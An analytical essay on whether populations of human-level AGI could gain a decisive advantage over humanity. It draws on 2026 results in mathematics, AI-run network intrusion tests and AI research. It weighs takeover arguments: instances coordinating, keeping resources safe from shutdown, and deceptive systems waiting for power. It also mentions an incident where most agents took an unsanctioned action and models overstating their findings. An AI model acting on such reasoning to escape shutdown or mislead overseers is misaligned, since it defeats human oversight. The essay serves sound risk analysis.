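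The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* treats groups with both human and AI members as a kind of agent, alongside artificial agents themselves. Danzig thinks the most immediate concern about machine intelligence is how bureaucracies and markets will use it. A ministry that ran a million AGI instances would keep its legal powers, local offices and voters, and would gain much of the speed and scale it lacks. Any AI system that opposed human institutions would have to deal with such organisations, whichever side was more powerful.

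A mixed institution that requires human approval can't act until people give it. Suppose a company needs 60 days of work to change a product and 5 days for managers to approve the change. AGI instances that work 50 times faster cut the total from 65 days to 6.2. A rival that lets its instances approve their own changes needs only 1.2 days. The first company can catch up by dropping the approvals, but its managers would then learn about the change only after it was made.

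## What AI systems have achieved so far with these advantages

Nobody has yet built an AGI that meets Google DeepMind's definition, but developers already run thousands of fast, identical agents on hard problems for days at a time. If speed, copying and the other advantages matter as much as Karnofsky expects, some of the benefit should already be visible. AI systems made very large gains in mathematics and computer security in 2026, but the gains are harder to see in AI research, where developers have the strongest reasons to use their own models.

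### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives a rough measure of the change in mathematics. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The rate had therefore risen from less than one a year to an annual rate of 64.

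djbinder credits the wave both to AI systems working alone and to mathematicians who relied heavily on them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people produced over the past decade. These shares don't support the idea that tireless copies are best suited to finding counterexamples, even though a machine can try millions of candidates and a single counterexample can refute a general statement.

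### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the equations allow this. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward and grows longer and thinner, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

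OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents reached their result. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, using a new internal model that was still in training. Some groups tried to prove that singularities never form in the Navier–Stokes equations, and others that they can. Staff also posed some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered the Euler question in about 50 hours.

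The Euler result convinced staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to read. Partway through the project, staff switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best insights and pass them on. In TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), one researcher compared the process to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups".

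The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it.

The group wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, which is close to the speed of the public models. A single instance would have needed a century to write that much at the same speed. Epoch AI equates a working day of human thought with 240,000 tokens, which makes the total about 2,400 person-years. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about three an hour each, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message, so they evidently spent most of their time working alone.

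Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) calculates that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. If computing costs fall by three quarters each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the Navier–Stokes run would cost about $6 in ten years.

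All four properties contributed to this project. A university could also assemble a large team, given time and money, but it could not move thousands of specialists from one problem to another within days, or replace every member with a better-trained version of the same person halfway through a project.

People still made several of the most important decisions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. They chose the target, decided when to concentrate on it and arranged for groups to share ideas. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the mathematicians supplied part of the central coordination.

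Other mathematicians may also have influenced where OpenAI looked. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and Codex, and had proved that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI began its project after hearing rumours that turned out to be about their work. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI then concentrated on outside forces, which most mathematicians had ignored and which its Navier–Stokes proof uses. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the rumours helped it by suggesting that AI could already solve problems this hard.

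### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to test whether models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

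GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, and the median cost was $168. The low price may matter more than the speed. A skilled human team has to choose its targets because its time is limited, but at that price anyone with a capable model that lacks safeguards could afford many attempts at once.

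Attacking a real company would be harder. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A real security team could disconnect machines or change passwords during an attack, and could use fast AI agents of its own. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

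### Inventing a training method

AI developers have the models, the chips and the expertise to use AI in their own research, so a large advantage should appear there early. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of one important part of that research. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique that was new to them and improved results as much as SDPO, a self-distillation method from a recent paper the models had never seen.

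GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time. Their write-ups also overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but still fell short of SDPO's gain, even though their training data included information about SDPO.

SDPO is a demanding standard because, unlike most ideas that researchers try, it worked well enough to publish. The test shows that the models fell short of a successful research team, but a typical researcher with the same budget might also have failed to match SDPO.

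In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the outcome suggests that an agent can carry out every technical step of a study and still fail to produce research that an expert would accept.

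Models also fall short on more ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy every time, was among the models that fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's later test.

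### How AI companies use AI

Judging by Anthropic's figures, AI already does much of the company's work. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but such a large increase in six months is hard to explain by generous ratings alone.

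Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress in AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

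The two companies' figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose code changes take 30% of a project's time. If people spend half as long on 88% of the changes and no time on the other 12%, the time spent on code falls by 56%, but the whole project goes only 1.2 times as fast. Even if code took no time, the project would go only about 1.4 times as fast. A 20% speed-up could easily go unnoticed in an index that also depends on spending, chips and luck.

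The amount of code is also a poor measure of its value. An engineer who can get a program written in minutes will ask for many that would not have been worth a day's work, such as a script to draw a chart for a single meeting or test an unlikely idea. These programs are useful, but 45 times as much code probably has much less than 45 times the value.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google DeepMind's models, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This seems to conflict with the October report. The situation may have changed since then, or he may have been describing how much AI contributes, while the report measured whether progress had accelerated. If each improvement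 is harder to find than the last, as with computer chips, a company might need a growing contribution from AI just to maintain the same pace.

### Why cheap checking helps

AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof, a test suite can check a program, and a simulated network can show whether an intruder reached the target. There is no comparable check for whether an agent has planned a good research project.

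Copies of a model are more useful when their answers are easy to check, because a developer can then accept a low success rate. OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that its model tried, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI also published a complete Lean proof for 42% of the 372.

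If the model had instead produced a plausible argument for each of the 4,000 problems, and an expert needed a week to check each one, finding the good ones would take about 80 years of expert work. Running ten times as many copies of the model would only produce more arguments to check. When a computer can check the arguments, the failed ones use only computing power.

Checking also helps developers train better models. TechSpot points out that a model can learn through repeated attempts and corrections when each attempt clearly passes or fails, which is harder to arrange for creative work or ethical questions. In fields where answers are easy to check, a model therefore learns more during training, and its users can then pick out its best answers.

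Epoch AI's test shows why checks have to be cheap as well as automatic. A computer could measure how well each new training method worked, but only after training a model with it. A few thousand dollars pays for a limited number of these experiments, and an agent that can afford fifty must choose them far more carefully than one that can afford a million.

A correct answer may still need a lot of human work before anyone can use it. Buckmaster and Alpöge verified their AI-assisted proof in Lean, but according to Scientific American, they found its written explanation barely readable and began working through it step by step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects uses to emerge if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas, though AI models might do that work too. Lean also can't be used to judge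 whether a theorem is important. Mathematicians had already done much of that judging when they decided which open problems deserved attention.

Checking is probably only part of the explanation. Mathematics and programming also involve little waiting on the physical world, and they have huge amounts of written material for training. AI might progress much more slowly in a field where results are easy to check but data is scarce.

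### Better models or more copies

The mathematical results are weak evidence about human-level AGI, because the models that produced them may have passed human level in mathematics. At the end of 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged models to be at about the level of a contest problem, and by May his assessment was out of date. Developers could already run thousands of fast copies in January, so copying doesn't explain why the major results came later in the year, after the models had improved.

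The October results are stronger evidence for this. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt.

| Result | Agents | Time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical October result | 1 | Equivalent of 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | 1 to 20 million |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | About 700 million, if they wrote as fast as the Navier–Stokes agents |
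| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion |

The token range for October is a rough estimate by Leech and colleagues. At Epoch AI's rate, it corresponds to 4 to 83 working days of human thought. Mathematicians had surely spent far longer than that on many of these problems, so the model must have used its time better than they did, not just thought for longer.

Part of the reason may be how much the model knows. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. The trick turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Mathematicians who knew every specialist's tricks would have an enormous advantage even if they were no faster or more numerous. That advantage comes from memory, which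 none of the four properties quite covers.

In the security test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to compromise Zero Energy in every attempt, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. The two models are equally easy to copy and run without rest, so the obvious explanation is that Astra is more skilled.

The number of copies still seems to matter for the hardest problems. One of the October papers proves a large part of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered this result "complete science fiction". OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing power than the others. A better model and more copies may work best together, with the model supplying good ideas and the copies exploring many of them at once.

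The advantages of better models and more copies are also hard to separate, because developers pool what many instances learn during training. An agent that solves a problem alone in October has therefore already benefited from the practice of thousands of other instances.

The same uncertainty affects the failures. If current models are worse than a good researcher at choosing what to try, their poor results in Epoch AI's test are weak evidence of how much a human-level system would gain from running thousands of copies. Studies such as Microsoft's avoid this problem by keeping the model fixed and varying the number of agents, but their tasks have been much smaller than a Millennium Prize problem.

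For Navier–Stokes, one useful experiment would give GPT-5.6 Sol the same problem, 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If it failed, that would show the newer model's skill was essential. The opposite experiment would give the newer model the same 130 billion tokens but only one agent. At its September pace, that agent would finish in about 2126.

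## Whether the combined advantage would be decisive

An advantage is decisive only if its holder could prevail over everyone who opposed it, even if they all joined forces. An advantage that wins nearly every contest of one kind is superior but not necessarily decisive. For example, a chess engine on a phone can beat every living human player, but this gives it no power over people. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post applies the standard of decisive advantage to AI. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity. He does not count manipulating people or leaving them less informed.

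A side can win most contests and still lack a decisive advantage. If it must win twenty in a row, a side that wins nine contests in ten has only a 12% chance of success. If it needs just one win and can keep trying, a 5% chance per attempt gives it a 95% chance of success over sixty independent attempts. Whether an AGI population's advantage would be decisive therefore depends heavily on whether people could switch it off after its first failure.

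People can also lose a lot without anyone gaining a decisive advantage. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as the ability to set goals and achieve them, and concludes that people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence. If a town's only large employer replaces its staff with software, the residents have less say over their future.

### The Decisive Advantage Thesis

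In a 2013 essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Danaher gave the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" to the claim that future AI systems could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over people. He wanted to show how much two well-known arguments depend on it.

One is the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. A machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. The other is what Danaher calls the doomsday argument:

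1. If something is vastly more powerful than people and its goals conflict with theirs, doom for people is likely.
2. Any AI cleverer than people is likely to be vastly more powerful than they are.
3. Its goals are likely to conflict with theirs.
4. So if such an AI exists, doom for people is likely.

The thesis supports the claim about power in the doomsday argument and a claim about skill at designing AI in Good's argument. These advantages are different, since a system could design superb AI models and still be unable to stop its owner from shutting it down, and a large enough population might win a war without being good at AI design.

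Danaher thinks Sotala's catalogue makes a reasonably powerful case for the thesis, but he objects that the advantages must also be "of the right kind". A better memory is an advantage, but it doesn't obviously lead to an intelligence explosion or to doom. He thinks the co-operative advantages come closest to supporting the doomsday argument, but he has doubts about them too, because self-interest might be a useful trick for any very intelligent machine, and even ants in a colony don't co-operate perfectly.

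Danaher was writing about AI smarter than people, but his objection is harder to answer for human-level AGI, because speed, numbers, persistence and copying are not forms of power in themselves. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts power into five kinds, and these four properties help much more with some than with others.

| Kind of power | Where it comes from | What the four properties add |
|---|---|---|
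| Epistemic | Research, databases, information networks | A great deal, except where experiments are slow |
| Narrative | Media and communication | Volume and speed, though not necessarily trust |
| Economic | Capital, banking, supply chains | Cheap labour, if someone will buy it |
| Authoritative | Law, democratic institutions, company boards | Little directly |
| Physical | Armed forces, police, infrastructure | Little without machines or people to act |

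*The Digital Gorilla* says that AI's epistemic and narrative power is the most obvious today, but that AI could in principle come to dominate all five kinds of power. A decisive advantage would require a way to turn the kinds in the upper rows of the table into those at the bottom.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky describes such a conversion. His argument has four premises:

1. **Skill.** AI systems can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
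2. **Numbers.** Their population soon rivals humanity's.
3. **Shared aims.** They co-ordinate with each other to disempower people.
4. **Resources.** They can turn their work into money, hardware and equipment, and keep enough of it safe from shutdown.

If all four are true, he concludes, humanity has "a civilization-level problem", even if no AI system is much cleverer than a person.

The skill premise assumes more than "human-level" suggests, because Karnofsky expects each system to match unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders. A median-level AGI would earn less and plan less well. In an online discussion, *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, one participant objects that a human-level mind running as many fast, perfectly co-ordinated copies is "literally a superintelligence", and that the first human-level minds might run fifty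 times slower than people. Calling the copies a superintelligence would not make them less dangerous, but the objection shows that the danger comes from their speed, numbers and co-ordination, each of which needs its own evidence.

There is little historical evidence about human-level skill. Participants in the same discussion note that hardly any capable, patient person has ever tried to destroy humanity. Some have tried to destroy smaller groups, and few have succeeded, but that is not very reassuring if AGI makes such attempts much easier to repeat.

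The several hundred million AI copies that Karnofsky estimates would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one. The copies couldn't do soldiers' physical work, such as guarding a power station, so the ratio is less alarming than it sounds. The chips expected by the end of 2027 also couldn't run that many copies, but the AI population would not need to match humanity's, because most people would play no active part in a conflict.

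Karnofsky assumes that the instances would share aims, and his argument depends heavily on that assumption. If 60% of equally capable instances joined an attempt and the other 40% helped people resist it, the attackers would outnumber the defending instances by only 1.5 to one, not counting human resources. If 95% joined, the ratio would be 19 to one. In the incident that METR investigated, about 58% of the agents took part in the unsanctioned action, though the rest stayed out of it rather than resisting. The ratio matters most in a close contest, and nobody knows what it would be in a real conflict.

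To support the resources premise, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks software is harmless because it has no body, since people and machines already act on instructions sent over a network. But nobody on Earth could cut off that population's electricity, whereas AGI instances would start out on computers that other people own. The analogy therefore assumes the independence that an argument for the resources premise needs to establish.

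### Electricity, chips and buildings

People make the chips that every instance runs on, guard the buildings that house them, and generate the electricity. Karnofsky still expects a large population of instances to find a way to avoid being switched off, partly because a modest amount of secure property could hold a very large number of them.

An off switch gives less protection when people rely heavily on the systems it controls. In 2026 a developer could shut down its models and inconvenience its customers. If AGIs ran hospitals, payments and food distribution, switching them all off would be more like cutting off a country's electricity. A government might hesitate for days, which would give a system that thinks 50 times faster than a person the equivalent of months to think.

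An AGI population would depend on people for electricity and chips. It would stop at once if it lost electricity, but would decline slowly without new chips. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. Until machines could run power stations and make chips without human crews, an AGI population that killed its opponents would soon lose electricity, so it would have to persuade or force people to keep working. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement, so this dependence doesn't rule out a decisive advantage, but it would be hard to control millions of skilled workers who can refuse or make deliberate mistakes.

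Robots that could build and repair the whole supply chain would end this dependence, even if AI became no cleverer. People may well build such robots because they would be profitable.

### Rival systems in many hands

Many companies and governments would have AGI, so no single system should be able to overpower the rest. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which is hard to obtain. They say the main techniques are widely known and rival states can match the leading models within months.

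A lead of a few months would not be worth much by itself. If the number of instances a developer can run grows tenfold a year, a rival six months behind can run about a third as many as the leader, and one three months behind can run more than half as many. The leader would need to use the time to gain a lasting advantage, such as control over the rival's supply of chips.

Karnofsky accepts that the balance of power is a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. He thinks the objection fails if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to work together, because the contest is then between all AI systems and all people, regardless of who owns the servers.

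His reply follows from the assumption of shared aims, but having many independent developers also makes that assumption less likely. Systems with different training would need a common interest and some way to trust each other in order to cooperate. Having many developers protects well against a fault in one developer's systems. That protection is weakest if the developers all use similar methods and data, or train on each other's outputs, because their systems may then share the same flaws.

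### The human head start

People already own nearly everything, write the laws and command the armies. Karnofsky answers that AGIs could earn a lot, and that their "virtual economy" might become at least as big as the human one. The time this would take depends on how fast each side's resources grow:

years to parity = ln(H / A) / ln(g_A / g_H)

Here H and A are the resources that people and AI systems control at the start, and g_H and g_A are the factors by which those resources grow each year. The table assumes that human resources grow by 3% a year.

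| Yearly growth of AI resources | AI starts with 1/100,000 as much | AI starts with 1/100 as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 years | 30 years |
| Doubling | 17 years | 7 years |
| Tenfold | 5 years | 2 years |

Sustained growth at a high rate can therefore overcome almost any head start. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the number of instances could grow at a tenfold rate, but this depends on people continuing to invest and make chips. AI systems that earned money by selling services would also need human customers. Their money would be useful only while banks and courts honoured their accounts, and a government that recognised a threat could freeze them. Such growth works best while no one sees a conflict, so it is much better suited to gaining influence than to winning an open fight.

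Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, makes a broader objection. He notes that physicists do not run the world, and that if intelligence were simply the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate.

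*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) puts a similar idea into a formula. It relates an actor's impact to intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control over things such as budgets, staff and infrastructure (C). Without weights, the formula is

impact = C + KC + IKC

Control appears in every term of the formula, so an actor with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is. An actor with a lot of control can have a large impact with little intelligence, as leaders of ordinary ability have shown after inheriting an autocratic state. The scores below are invented to illustrate the formula.

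| Actor | I | K | C | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ruler | 1 | 1 | 100 | 300 |
| AGI population with no control | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| AGI population with a little control | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Ruler who commands the AGI population | 50 | 10 | 100 | 51,100 |

The AGI population has nearly as much impact as the ruler with a two-hundredth of the control, so even small grants of control matter. The formula also treats control as fixed, but the dispute is largely about whether intelligence can be used to gain it.

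A commenter on Patel's essay argues that the combined advantage can be decisive. In the commenter's view, human power depends on combining people with different abilities, since a great physicist may be hopeless at politics. An AI could have both kinds of skill, and thousands of copies could pursue one goal. The commenter imagines a model a thousand times more capable than people, so the argument does not apply directly to human-level AGI. But Patel's evidence supports part of it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. Ability that brings an individual little power may bring a population a great deal, and an AGI developer would have a population of copies. Patel also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways.

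### Warning signs

People might notice the danger early and stop it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, in which people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to succeed together.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic because organisations test a technology in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would never be put in charge of a factory. A system might behave well only until it had enough power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to help detect deception.

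Testing works well against a system that misunderstands its instructions. It gives less assurance about one that understands them and waits for a chance to act against them, because such a system would behave well in minor roles. A warning also doesn't guarantee a strong response. The incident that METR investigated happened in the summer of 2026, and that September OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on a single problem.

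*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to think about how much time people would have:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is society's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Suppose that C_AI rises from 10 to 40 while C_control rises from 50 to 60. The gap narrows from 40 to 20, but C_control is still higher, so a worsening trend alone does not show that control is inadequate. In practice the two quantities have no common unit, and nobody can tell from the trend when C_AI would exceed C_control. The trend still matters for planning, since building up control takes years. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote in November that AI systems capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, or might not.

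### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming rivals to it. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They argue that analysts should ask about power instead of intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment.

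A 2025 guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology" explains that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. For example, making a model more capable does not give it permission to operate a power station. The guide also argues that people can keep AI under control without first perfecting its goals, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard.

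Part of this view can be tested. The guide repeats a prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If this is right, speed and copying would add little to two of the skills most useful in a struggle for power. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replies that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. The guide answers that forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from huge amounts of computation.

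The usual evidence for the normal-technology view is that companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology, but this does not settle what would happen in a conflict. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything, so they rely on better defences, such as secure infrastructure, rather than on slow adoption. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly objects to concluding from gradual effects that AI is an ordinary tool.

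The external limits also depend partly on choice. The guide says that they "are (and should be)" outside AI systems, and calls the framework a prescription as much as a prediction. A company that gives AI agents control of its accounts and equipment removes some of these limits. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

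### Humans and other animals

A common argument that the advantage would be decisive compares people with chimpanzees. Human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, yet people decide whether chimpanzees survive. By the same reasoning, a modest advantage might give AI similar power over people.

The comparison leaves out culture. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time people with brains much like ours lived in small bands. Farming, cities and science came in roughly the last 12,000 years, as people built on what earlier generations had learned. Narayanan argues in a keynote talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that a visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent because they have more learning and better tools, although their biology is no better.

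When early humans gained the ability to accumulate knowledge, no other animal could do so to nearly the same extent. AGI would enter a world where people already have language, libraries and laboratories, and can use AI in a way that chimpanzees could not use human inventions. Narayanan therefore describes a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, which he thinks people can win.

This is a good objection to the comparison with apes, but it doesn't show that people are safe. An AGI would start with much of human culture in its weights. If its copies could reliably combine what they learned, their shared knowledge might also outgrow human culture. People using AI would share in the results, but only as fast as they could understand or were willing to trust them.

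Conflicts between human societies are a closer comparison, because the opponents have equal natural ability. Some societies have conquered others through better organisation, weapons and ships, so an AGI would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat humanity. But no society has conquered all the others. Even the largest empires faced rivals and depended on the co-operation of many of the people they ruled.

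### When people own the advantage

Many of the obstacles disappear if the AGIs work for a person, company or government that already has the legal standing and legitimacy AI systems lack. In the formula for impact, the ruler who commands the AGI population scores about 200 times as high as either the ruler alone or the AGI population with a little control.

Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most labour, the amount of inference an actor can run will determine its economic power, much as labour does today. By that measure OpenAI, with roughly 11% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, would be a major power but far from a dominant one. It would also remain subject to a government that could seize its data centres.

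A government is better placed to turn AGI into a decisive advantage, at least over its own citizens. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who can refuse orders. If AGIs and the machines they control could do this work, a ruler would need the consent of far fewer people. Prevailing over other states is much harder, because they would have their own AGIs and some have nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz suggests that sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence, but he is discussing superintelligence. Human-level AGIs, however numerous, would still have to build and test whatever they designed.

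Owners might not keep the advantage, either. Anthony Aguirre's paper "Control Inversion", described in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), argues that AI will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it as a tool does. Suppose a minister has to approve 10,000 AI recommendations a day. Reading one day's recommendations at a minute each would take about four working weeks. The minister could still sign them all unread, but the AGIs would in effect be making the decisions. Mowshowitz also distinguishes nominal control from control that people can exercise in practice.

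Narayanan thinks it would be dystopian for AI systems to own companies and hire and fire people, even if the systems did what their developers intended. He also thinks politics can prevent this. A law that applied to every company would help, because a company that kept people in charge on its own could lose business to faster rivals.

### Conditions for a decisive advantage

An AGI population acting for itself would probably have a decisive advantage over humanity if all of these conditions held together:

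- Nearly all capable AI systems take the same side, including those that people rely on for defence.
- The systems can keep their electricity, chips and buildings without willing human help.
- People recognise the conflict too late, or depend on the systems too much to shut them down.
- The systems control enough machinery or armed force to stop people from recovering.

A government that owned the AGIs could dominate its own population if it had reliable control over the systems and enough machines to replace the people who might refuse its orders. For it to dominate the world, its rivals would also have to be unable to catch up in time or to deter it.

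None of the following would be enough alone:

- **Better performance on most cognitive tasks**, if people still control what the systems can act on.
- **More instances than there are human workers**, if competing owners run them and the instances do not act together.
- **A lead of a few months**, unless the leader can use it to stop rivals from catching up.
- **Great wealth**, if courts and governments can take it away.
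- **Much faster planning**, if every important step needs a person's approval and that person can understand the plan well enough to refuse.
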